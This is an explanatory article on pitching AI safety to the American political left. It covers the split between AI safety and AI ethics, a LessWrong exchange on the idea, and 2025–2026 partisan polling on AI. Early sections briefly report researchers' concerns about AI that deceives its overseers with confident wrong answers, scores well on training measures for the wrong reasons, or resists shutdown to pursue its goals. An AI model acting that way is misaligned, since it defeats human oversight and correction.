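# Framing AI safety for the political left: the argument from corporate power and the risks of partisanship

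## What is the proposal to frame AI safety for the left?

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, especially from systems that people cannot control. The field developed among philosophers and computer scientists, who rarely addressed any political party. Now that voters and legislators are discussing AI, some people who worry about it want to win over groups that have kept their distance, including the political left. One proposal is to start from a belief that socialists, trade unionists and progressives already hold, which is that large corporations pursue profit at everyone else's expense. Advocates could then present an uncontrollable AI system as a more extreme example of something powerful that pursues a goal without regard for people.

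Whether the proposal could work depends on politics as much as on AI. Most of the polls, message experiments and party fights on the subject come from the United States, so the question is mostly about American politics.

### What AI safety researchers fear

Misuse means that a person uses an AI system for a harmful purpose, as when a hacker gets its help in attacking critical infrastructure. Misalignment means that the system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a system whose confident answers survive human scrutiny even though the system, in some sense, knows they are wrong. A company can guard against misuse by vetting its users and protecting its model from theft. Vetting users does not address misalignment, so the developer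 has to train the system differently or else treat it like an untrusted insider and limit what it can access.

Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment by the developer's intentions. An AI system that harms the public while doing exactly what its corporate owner wants is therefore neither misused nor misaligned. Some such harms would count as what they call structural risks, which arise from incentives, culture and the way many organisations and systems interact. They leave these risks out of their plan because, they argue, a developer can do little about them without new norms or institutions. Much of what the left dislikes about the technology industry falls into this excluded category.

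Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, come closer to the left's worry. They hold that misaligned AI could be catastrophic, but that AI which obeys people also creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by those people. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make such misuse more likely, though they think other techniques could in principle avoid this tradeoff between the two risks.

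The fear of losing control of AI starts with how developers build it. They train an AI system rather than writing out its goals line by line. Training repeatedly adjusts the system towards behaviour that scores well on a measure that only approximates what developers want, so the system can score well for the wrong reasons. People may notice this while they can still judge its work. But Shah and colleagues see no fundamental barrier that would stop AI at the human level, and they expect supervision to grow harder as the gap in ability widens. They also find it plausible that AI will speed up the research that produces better AI, which would leave little time to spot and correct mistakes.

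Those who fear extinction add that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so a very capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to resist shutdown. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace this argument to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky holds that any superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all mental work) built with current methods would escape control and cause human extinction.

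It is hard to say how many experts accept the whole chain. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5% and the mean as 16.2%, which suggests that a minority gave very high estimates. An audience at Harvard averaged 50.5% on a similar question before a public event on the subject, but this was a self-selected group. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) adds that many AI experts have had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Reading more would not necessarily make them more worried, since some may have skipped the literature because they found its premise far-fetched.

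Prominent individuals have been blunter. In 2023 hundreds of them signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reproduces the statement. It also cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) cites higher guesses from two people. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI, according to a press report, puts it at 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown.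 It may matter more to a left-wing audience that so many of the people giving the warnings have worked for, or run, the companies that build the technology.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and 91 co-authors (2026), is the nearest thing to an official assessment. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. According to Computer Weekly, the experts judged in February 2026 that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control, and that the evidence did not show when or how they might become able to. AI has advanced considerably since then.

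### The older quarrel with AI ethics

Some people dispute that "AI safety" should mean preventing catastrophe. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against any sharp boundary between catastrophic harms and other harms. On this view, a biased hiring system would also raise a safety problem. The dispute has a history because a separate field, usually called AI ethics, has long studied the harms that existing systems cause.

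AI ethics and AI safety have different origins. AI ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science, and gained momentum when AI systems in use began to do visible harm. It typically studies discrimination, surveillance and the treatment of workers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a comparison of research papers from both fields, lists the algorithmic management of employees and unequal environmental damage among the concerns found mostly in AI ethics. The work distinctive to AI safety is more technical, such as attempts to interpret a model's inner workings or monitor its written reasoning. When a system does harm, a safety researcher tends to look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher tends to look for the social inequality that the system has absorbed and spread.

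The quarrel became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes how a group of researchers who were also working to limit the harms of AI objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers and neglected damage the industry was already doing. Critics on the ethics side also called the safety community elitist and socially narrow, and accused it of drawing money and regulators' attention away from people already suffering harm. Safety researchers replied that their critics had dismissed the risk of uncontrollable AI without sound arguments, and some compared working only on present harms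 to rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic.

Bristow and colleagues consider the picture of two camps a caricature. They say the two sides agree on a lot, including the need for regulation and the view that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously. But they also identify a real disagreement about whether AI could escape human control. People on the safety side generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build autonomous systems beyond human control, while those on the ethics side put the probability near zero for the foreseeable future. Anyone who holds the second view would naturally see money spent on the problem as wasted.

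Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 to measure how separate the safety and ethics fields are. They classed authors as safety, ethics or mixed by the keywords in their papers, which are a crude test of what someone believes. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between safety and ethics. The 83.1% figure covers only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and 51% of those authors had used the vocabulary of both fields.

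AI ethics is an academic field, not a branch of the left, but it covers subjects that socialists and trade unionists already care about. Its objections to AI safety are also the ones a left-wing listener is most likely to have heard, so anyone presenting the proposal to such an audience is joining an existing argument.

### The left, liberals and the Democratic Party

In American usage, "liberal" and "left" mean different things, although conservatives often treat them as one. Liberals are the mainstream centre-left, close to the leadership and donors of the Democratic Party. A liberal may want to tax and regulate technology companies while admiring what they make, and some of those companies' executives have been liberals. The left consists of socialists, the labor movement and progressives who want to limit corporate power itself and often regard those executives as opponents.

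The Democratic Party contains both. America's two-party system gives left-wing politicians little room outside it. Bernie Sanders, for example, a senator who calls himself a democratic socialist, sits as an independent but votes with the Democrats and twice sought their presidential nomination. But many union members vote Republican. A poll that compares Democrats with Republicans therefore reveals little about the left.

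American political labels don't match European ones. In much of Europe, a "liberal" party favours free markets, as the Free Democrats do in Germany, while an American liberal is closer to a moderate social democrat. The American left's closest European counterparts are the trade unions and parties such as Die Linke in Germany and La France Insoumise in France. Where several parties compete, a cause can be associated with the left without being associated with half the country, which is much harder in the United States.

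Three terms from the study of public opinion describe how a cause becomes associated with a political side. Framing is the choice of which aspect of an issue to stress, which can change how people judge it. A politician can present the same new data center as a source of construction jobs or as a cause of higher household electricity bills. A party cue is a signal of where a party or its leaders stand, which supporters use to form their own opinion. For example, a voter who has never thought about licensing AI models may decide she favors it after hearing that her party's senators do. Polarization is growing disagreement between parties, whether among their politicians, their voters or both. The standard American example is climate change, on which Republicans and Democrats were once fairly close and are now far apart. Bristow and colleagues cite climate change and the Covid-19 pandemic as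 cases in which politicization weakened the response to a shared problem.

In practice, people often encounter a frame and a cue together. If socialists are the only politicians who describe AI in terms of corporate greed, a conservative who hears that argument also learns that it comes from socialists.

### The exchange on LessWrong

A brief version of the proposal appears in a comment on *Multinational corporations as optimizers*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk where much of the early discussion of AI safety took place. A user called sudo-nym wrote the post after noticing that people in leftist circles, like those in AI safety, were discussing how to deal with powerful entities indifferent to human beings, though the leftists meant corporations. The post mainly asked the two groups to exchange ideas. The commenter saw in it a plausible way to spread awareness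 of AI safety on the left.

That commenter attached a warning. If nobody introduced a conservative analogy at the same time, AI safety might turn into a leftist issue.

The person who replied had tried the pitch on people on the left and found most of them even more skeptical than others that highly capable AI could exist at all. They seemed to assume that progress had already peaked. Another participant asked whether they saw hardware and cost as the obstacle, or whether they believed humans could not engineer "true" intelligence. The answer was that people on the left gave the same range of reasons as everyone else, but that more of them gave such reasons.

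The writer of the same reply disputed the warning about partisanship. They thought AI safety was already "a liberal issue, and only a liberal issue", and that the way liberal chief executives talked about it had offended both right-wingers and leftists. Getting "the actual left on board" might then broaden its support. The writer added "Not sure", and said they had certainly seen leftists worry about AI aligned to megacorporations, meaning AI that reliably does what its corporate owner wants, regardless of the effect on others.

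The thread makes four claims: that AI safety was an exclusively liberal cause, that leftists feared AI that serves large companies, that the left was unusually doubtful about very capable AI, and that a left-wing pitch without a conservative counterpart could make the issue partisan. All four predate the AI politics of 2025 and 2026. Three seem to come from one person, who was generalising from private conversations and offered no figures. Polls can show who now supports AI safety and who doubts the technology, but the warning about partisanship is a forecast to check against experiments and events.

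The claims about the left's fears and doubts are consistent. A warehouse worker can fear software that sets the pace of work for her employer's benefit and still think that talk of superintelligence is a sales pitch. Her grievance is with AI aligned to a corporation, which she already faces and which requires no great advance in the technology. An appeal to corporate power would then win her agreement about the company without changing her mind about the question that matters most to AI safety, which is whether anyone could build a system that the company itself cannot control.

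People in the same community have tried to supply a conservative counterpart. *Making a conservative case for alignment* presents preventing AI from disempowering humans as "conservative in the most fundamental sense", because it preserves humanity and its deepest values. The commenter's condition, however, was that the two appeals be made at the same time, and nobody on a forum can control which one the public hears first.

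## Is AI safety a liberal cause?

Many Republicans in Washington came to treat AI safety as a liberal project, partly because of who funded it and which president first acted on it. Voters have never split as clearly along party lines. Majorities of both parties want more regulation of AI, though Democrats go further on most questions.

### How the label arose

A Republican who looked into where AI safety's money came from would have found Democratic donors. Effective altruists, who try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good, took up the danger of uncontrollable AI well before politicians did. Their largest funder, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who has also given heavily to Democratic candidates. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud, was a celebrated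 effective altruist and one of the Democrats' biggest donors in 2022, although he said afterwards that he had quietly given about as much to Republicans. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices.

In October 2023, President Joe Biden, a Democrat, signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share the results of their safety tests with the government. It also directed agencies to guard against discrimination by algorithms and to protect workers, so it covered the concerns of both AI safety and AI ethics. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, complaining that it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

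The word "safety" also caused trouble because people already associated it with content moderation. Social media companies had long used the name "trust and safety" for the teams that removed hate speech and misinformation, which many conservatives considered censorship. AI companies used "safety" both for training a chatbot not to produce offensive text and for training it not to help build a weapon. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War, and critics on the right took this as proof that developers were building liberal politics into their models. People who remembered those pictures could take a call for AI safety as a call to make models more liberal.

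In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the federal AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the next month Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in government. But the renamed office still evaluates models for risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and has agreements with several large companies to test their most advanced models, according to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026).

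In October 2025, David Sacks, the investor whom Trump appointed as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of frightening people to obtain regulations that suited it, and of trying to bring in "woke AI" through the laws of Democratic states. Anthropic had hired former Biden officials, and its head, Dario Amodei, had supported Kamala Harris in 2024, which made the charge easier to believe. The dispute later extended to the company's government business. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Trump and his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after it refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

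In September 2026, after current and former Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill everyone, Trump called such warnings a "hoax" (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) describes him raging online that week against "so-called doomers".

Trump met with the companies before the end of the month. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) describes a voluntary accord to "self-police" that he signed with leaders from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and xAI. Reuters reported that in early November he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". He had softened his position more on whether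 AI was dangerous than on whether governments should do much about it.

Some Republicans in office broke with the White House on AI regulation. In the summer of 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, note that 17 Republican governors had publicly opposed the moratorium. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced a bill with a Democratic colleague to protect AI company employees who report safety risks. Politicians can back measures like these without fearing superintelligence, but these examples show that some Republicans also support regulating AI.

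### An opponent without friends in the party

Sacks's choice of target is puzzling, because many of the people who worry about AI want to stop it from taking jobs, and they are often more hostile to technology than AI safety advocates are. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, discusses this in his 2025 essay *The Devil You Know*. He calls safety advocates perhaps the least left-aligned and most pro-technology opponents of the "tech right", his term for the technology investors and executives around Trump.

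His explanation begins with the tech right's weakness. The group brings the Republican Party money, expertise and business connections but few voters, and most of those live in California, which Republicans won't win anyway. Unlike the Christian right, software engineers can't threaten to stay home in a close state. So the tech right has done best on subjects that most voters ignored, and has been careful about which Republicans it fights.

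If Sacks had dismissed fears about jobs or children's mental health as he dismissed fears of catastrophe, powerful Republican lawmakers would have started questioning his place in the president's circle. Attacking AI safety advocates carried no such risk within the party. "There are no effective altruists in the GOP, no AI safety senators," Leicht writes. He grants that grudges within Silicon Valley also played a part, as did the safety movement's own mistakes, including some hasty political alignments.

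Nobody can check the argument against Sacks's private reasons, but it does explain an otherwise odd choice of enemy. It also implies that the liberal label is weak evidence of what safety advocates believe, since they could be a convenient opponent even if they were all libertarians.

Leicht's claim that AI safety has no senators was already slightly too strong when he made it. He mentioned safety provisions in a bill from senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, but discounted them because legislators can propose bills that are unlikely to pass without having to govern. He predicted that as AI became a bigger public issue, the tech right would have to fight other Republicans and might lose its place to populists who understood the technology less well. So he urged safety advocates to make a deal with the tech right instead of hoping it would lose power. Steve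 Bannon and other populist critics of AI could give AI safety the Republican base it lacks, but on Leicht's account their commitment to it may be incidental.

### How an executive can offend both sides

The reply on LessWrong blamed liberal chief executives for putting off both right-wingers and leftists. A conservative might see such an executive as a Democratic donor who wants the government to control who may build AI, and whose chatbot may have lectured her. A socialist might see the same man as someone who expects to grow rich by building a technology that he says might kill everyone. Both may suspect that he wants rules his own firm can afford and its smaller rivals cannot. A left-wing opponent of monopolies could repeat Sacks's accusation against Anthropic almost word for word.

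The suspicion extends beyond activists. Alvanetta Alexander, a Democrat and informatics nurse who uses AI, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that companies asked to regulate themselves "regulate toward their own interest".

Still, the picture of the liberal AI executive is out of date. Sam Altman of OpenAI, once a Democratic donor, has appeared beside Trump at the White House. Elon Musk, who spent heavily to elect Trump in 2024, agreed with Altman and Amodei in September 2026 that the industry should pace its development of AI, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026).

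The Axios Harris poll, which ranks the reputations of 100 well-known companies each year, gives some idea of how voters see AI firms. OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. Nvidia, Meta and X also score higher among Republicans. Anthropic, which entered the ranking in 2026, has a one-point gap and ranks 15th overall, while OpenAI ranks 68th. If talk of catastrophe from a chief executive who backed Kamala Harris repelled Republicans in general, Anthropic should score clearly lower among them than among Democrats. The effect may not show because few people know the company well. Only 6% of American adults use its chatbot, Claude, according to the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

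### How worried are the two parties?

Democrats and Republicans report similar levels of general concern about AI. In a June 2025 Pew survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about its growing use (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*).

From 2021 until then, Republicans had been more worried about AI than Democrats. In 2023, whatever the politics of AI safety among donors and officials, about 59% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 46% of Democrats. Republican concern then fell, while Democratic concern, which had been 31% in 2021, kept rising. Trump's enthusiasm for AI may have reassured some Republicans, but it can't explain the Democratic increase, much of which happened while Biden was president.

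Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found in July that 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats saw AI as a risk to society. These figures include everyone who considered it at least somewhat risky, a threshold so low that it left little room for a difference between the parties.

Trump and Harris voters differ more when the question is about a more severe risk. Politico asked in September 2026 how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and *Poll* gives the answers by 2024 vote. In both groups, 17% thought it almost certain. When those who saw a significant risk are included, the totals are 34% of Trump voters and 43% of Harris voters. Including those who saw a moderate risk raises them to 61% and 72%. Harris voters were clearly more worried overall, though Blaze Media stressed how closely the two sides agreed, which is fair for those who thought it almost certain.

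A month later, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked which risks from the growth of AI were high. According to The Pulse of NH, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans rated human extinction a high risk. Majorities of both parties saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers and eliminate many jobs. The parties were much further apart on economic inequality than on extinction, with 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans calling inequality a high risk. That should matter to anyone who plans to base the case for AI safety on corporate power, because inequality is the risk on the list closest to that argument.

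### Dislike of AI

People can like AI and still think it is dangerous. Julie Durham, a 60-year-old Republican from Toccoa, Georgia, jokingly calls ChatGPT her boyfriend and talks to it about her travel plans. She also told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that she was scared of where its information about her might end up, and that both government and companies should be accountable.

The parties differ more in how they feel about AI. Smith (2026), in *Poll*, reports an NBC News survey from early 2026 in which 56% of Democrats had negative feelings about AI and 20% had positive ones, while Republicans split evenly at 33% each. In April, Fox News (2026) found that 53% of Republicans viewed AI favourably and 61% of Democrats viewed it unfavourably. Independents were the most hostile group, at 64% unfavourable, which makes it harder to explain dislike of AI by loyalty to the Democrats.

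In the October poll, 57% of Republicans said AI was good for them personally, while 55% of Democrats said it was bad for them. Republicans were almost evenly divided on whether it was good for society. In the Axios Harris poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year. The Democratic figure is hard to reconcile with the Washington Times's statement that Democrats have almost no favourable view of AI companies.

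### Support for rules

More regulation of AI is popular in both parties, but more so among Democrats. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that in early spring, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In Georgia in October, 82% of Democratic likely voters and 61% of Republican ones wanted the government to do more, rather than leave companies to regulate themselves.

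A difference of about 20 points is real but modest by American standards. Eichen and colleagues found that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted strict regulation in April 2025, and they describe the two groups as "of one mind". They also found that party made no significant difference after adjusting for ideology, race, age and other traits. But ideology and party overlap so much that adjusting for ideology removes much of the difference between the parties. A conservative Republican and a liberal Democrat could still disagree, and the adjusted result would attribute their disagreement to ideology.

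The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants AI development to be more cautious, asked 1,007 likely voters more than twenty questions about AI on 10 and 11 June 2026. The same people answered every question, so differences between the answers cannot come from different samples. 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported government testing of models for national security risks, and 72% of each party supported a bill requiring companies to test their most powerful systems before release. But given a choice between no regulation and a temporary ban on building more powerful systems, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban.

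The wording helps to explain why support for testing was highest among Republicans. Respondents read that the federal government, which Trump led, was already working with companies on testing. The question also mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, but not discrimination or jobs. A Republican could therefore support testing as a defence measure taken by an administration she had voted for.

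Support for the proposed ban also needs a caveat, because the only alternative offered was a rule-free industry in which users bore all responsibility for illegal acts. When the AI Policy Institute offered guardrails (mandatory safety measures for the most advanced models) as the alternative, support for the ban fell to 26% among Democrats and 18% among Republicans, and most people in both parties preferred guardrails.

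The poll's questions on loss of control got the highest agreement. Some 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Poll respondents tend to agree with statements, especially ones that mention no downside, so the true level of support is probably lower. The similarity between the parties is more informative, since this tendency should affect both similarly.

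### Trust in the parties and the government

Voters don't reliably trust Democrats more than Republicans on AI, as they might if they saw AI safety as a liberal cause. In the New York Times/Siena poll that Rothschild describes, published on 15 September 2026, Republicans led 42% to 40% on AI, within the margin of error. It was the only issue in that poll on which they led. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats. In October, the ABC poll had Democrats ahead 26% to 19%, with 49% trusting neither party.

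The share of people who pick a party depends heavily on whether pollsters offer "neither" as an answer. Almost everyone picked one when Fox asked in April, with 51% choosing Democrats and 46% Republicans. In polls that offered "neither", it was the most common answer. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports a September Associated Press-NORC poll in which about four in ten adults trusted neither party.

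Partisan loyalty is more visible when a survey question mentions a politician. When Annenberg asked whether Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes. That 65-point gap was the smallest among the eight policy areas in the survey. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. About 22% of each party thought Harris and Trump would have done much the same on AI, roughly double the share who thought so about the economy.

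Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to distrust the government as a regulator of AI, a reversal since 2024. That year, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats told Pew they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, the figures were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats. Over the same two years, a 12-point partisan gap opened in confidence in AI companies, where there had been none. Democrats still wanted regulation more than Republicans did, but fewer of them trusted the people who would be doing it.

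Republicans disagree about Trump's handling of AI. In October, 80% of those who identified with his MAGA movement approved of it, compared with 49% of other Republicans. This fits Leicht's expectation of conflict within the party, although other Republicans may also approve of Trump less on most subjects.

None of these surveys separates the left from liberals. Even polls that sort people by ideology usually have no option for socialists, who have to call themselves liberal.

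### Competition with China

The most common argument against slowing AI down is that China would catch up. It swayed few voters in either party when pollsters set it against caution. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports a June 2024 AI Policy Institute poll in which 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to being the first country with extremely powerful AI. In December 2025 Fox News found that eight in ten voters favoured careful development and two in ten wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Republicans and conservatives were more likely than others to want rapid progress, though most of them also chose caution.

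Neither question required people to accept falling behind. Politico's September 2026 poll came closer. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes its finding that Americans were split on whether to slow down if this meant potentially losing ground, and that Trump's voters in particular put weight on keeping the lead. Among Harris voters, 58% favoured pausing AI development to reduce the risks and 28% favoured continuing without a pause, compared with 44% and 40% of Trump voters. Republicans who think AI might destroy humanity can therefore still oppose a pause if they believe a rival would carry on.

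The parties also differ on working with other countries. Six in ten Democrats told Fox News (2026) in May that the United States should coordinate its AI regulation with other governments, and six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. The gap was much smaller when the AI Policy Institute compared shared safety standards to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation, with 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans approving. Respondents to that poll heard arguments for and against the standards, including a warning that China might keep developing AI without restrictions.

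Republicans are more willing than Democrats to restrict AI when the restriction falls on an adversary. In June 2026, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls on AI software and hardware. In 2024, 73% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats supported making it illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries.

In an early 2026 Annenberg poll, only 5% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans thought AI would have a positive effect on "U.S. competition with China". Annenberg's press release treats the question as being about relations between the two countries rather than who is winning, and some respondents may have read it that way too. When ABC asked about "U.S. dominance in AI technology", 41% of Republicans and 25% of Democrats saw a big chance of it.

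### Did the gap widen in 2026?

Someone reading the polls in date order might conclude that AI became a partisan issue during 2026. The table gives the main results.

| Date | Poll and source | Sample | Question or answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2025 | UMass Amherst, Eichen and colleagues | National sample of adults | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60% | 53% |
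| Apr 2025 | UMass Amherst, Eichen and colleagues | Same | Government should strictly regulate AI | 66% | 54% |
| Jun 2025 | Pew, Anderson and Bishop | 5,023 adults | More concerned than excited about AI's increased use in daily life | 51% | 50% |
| Feb 2026 | Pew Research Center | US adults | Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 74% | 61% |
| Feb–Mar 2026 | NBC News, Smith | 1,000 registered voters | Negative feelings about AI | 56% | 33% |
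| Feb–Mar 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 adults | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% |
| Apr 2026 | Fox News | Voters | View of AI | 61% unfavourable | 53% favourable |
| May 2026 | Fox News | 1,002 registered voters | Regulation should put protecting the public before promoting innovation | 83% | 77% |
| Published May 2026 | Axios Harris, The Washington Times | US public | Opinion of AI became more positive in the past year | 35% | 44% |
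| Jun 2026 | AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters | Support government safety testing of AI models | 56% | 65% |
| Jun 2026 | AI Policy Institute | Same | Prefer a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation | 73% | 56% |
| Jul 2026 | University of Wisconsin–Madison | US public | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% |
| Sep 2026 | Politico, Blaze Media | 2,064 adults, by 2024 vote | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 72% | 61% |
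| Sep 2026 | Rasmussen Reports | 1,074 likely voters | Government needs to regulate AI | 64% of all voters | 64% of all voters |
| Sep 2026 | AP-NORC, Los Angeles Times | US adults | AI is developing too fast | About three-quarters | About half |
| Oct 2026 | ABC/Post/Ipsos, The Pulse of NH | 2,545 adults; half the sample for some questions | High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 40% | 24% |
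| Oct 2026 | ABC/Post/Ipsos, The Pulse of NH | Same | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 80% | 54% |
| Oct 2026 | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution | 1,000 likely voters in Georgia | Government should do more to regulate AI, not leave it to companies | 82% | 61% |

Few pairs of rows allow a fair comparison. The apparent growth in the gap on danger to humanity, from 7 points in April 2025 to 16 in October 2026, may come from a difference in wording. The first question was whether AI would threaten humanity's future, and the second was whether the risk of extinction was high. In Politico's poll alone, the gap ranged from zero to 11 points depending on how severe a risk one counts.

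Democrats and Republicans were moving in the same direction on AI at least up to July 2026. The cleanest test is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), because the centre asked largely the same people the same questions twice. Between early spring and summer, the share who thought the government had done too little about AI rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. The gap narrowed from 24 points to 22, a change small enough to be chance. Opposition to a new data center nearby rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, so that gap did not widen either.

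The gap on regulation was not new either. In a September 2024 YouGov poll, cited in a digest from the advocacy group Public Citizen, 83% of Harris supporters and 66% of Trump supporters wanted more regulation of the AI industry. Of the 40 industries in the poll, AI was the one Trump's supporters were most eager to regulate.

Annenberg finished its second round before Trump's attacks in September, and the best evidence of a later split comes from polls on the pace of AI. In a poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about half of Republicans. Nearly all the difference between the polls is among Republicans, as one would expect if they had taken a cue from the president. However, the two pollsters used different samples and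 wording, which could also explain a good part of the difference.

If there was such a cue, it did not turn most Republicans against regulation. In October, a month after the president had called the warnings a hoax, the ABC poll used wording close to Annenberg's and found that 54% of Republicans said the government was not doing enough.

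## What does the left fear about AI that serves corporations?

The person who replied on LessWrong had seen leftists worry about AI aligned to megacorporations. Left-wing politicians, magazines and campaign groups have since voiced that worry many times, but they often combine three fears that rest on different assumptions about the technology. The first is that employers will use AI against their workers, the second is that a few owners will gain lasting power through machines that obey them, and the third is that companies will build machines that obey nobody. Only the third is squarely about AI safety, and a person can hold any of the three without the others.

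### Distrust of AI companies

Distrust of AI companies extends beyond the left. Demand Progress, a progressive group that campaigns against corporate power, published a survey of 2,257 likely voters by Tavern Research in December 2025. According to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*, only 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted AI companies to "adequately prioritize safety". Some 81% of Democrats, 81% of independents and 74% of Republicans agreed that large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy.

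Demand Progress could use these numbers to press the Democratic leaders, Chuck Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries, to fight Republicans in Congress who were trying to stop states from regulating AI. The one-sided statement about influence probably inflated agreement, but that can't easily explain why Republicans came so close to Democrats on a complaint that socialists have made for years. Among independents, 62% wanted Schumer and Jeffries to block the Republican effort, compared with 56% of Democrats.

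The survey doesn't show why people distrusted the companies. Emily Peterson-Cassin, the group's policy director, said voters were angry about chatbots telling teenagers to kill themselves, but a voter worried about her job, or about human extinction, could have given the same answers. Union contracts, speeches and bills are more specific, though they come from leaders and writers who may not be typical of the left.

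### Employers using AI against workers

Trade unions were bargaining over AI before most politicians paid it much attention. The Writers Guild of America went on strike for nearly five months in 2023 and won a contract that stops Hollywood studios from requiring writers to use AI, or from using its output to reduce a writer's credit. The Teamsters, whose members include truck drivers, twice persuaded California's legislature to pass bills requiring a trained human in heavy self-driving trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed both, which shows how sharply the labor movement can disagree with liberals who are friendly to the technology industry.

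Workers can lose even if AI never does their jobs well. *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted* is Kelly Hayes's interview for the left-wing outlet Truthout with Brian Merchant, a journalist who writes about the history of automation. Merchant leaves open how many jobs AI can replace. He argues that investors funded the boom because they expected AI to replace labor, and that bosses can exploit this expectation immediately. A boss can tell an illustrator not to ask for a raise because software might do the work, then try the software and hire cheap contract labor if it fails.

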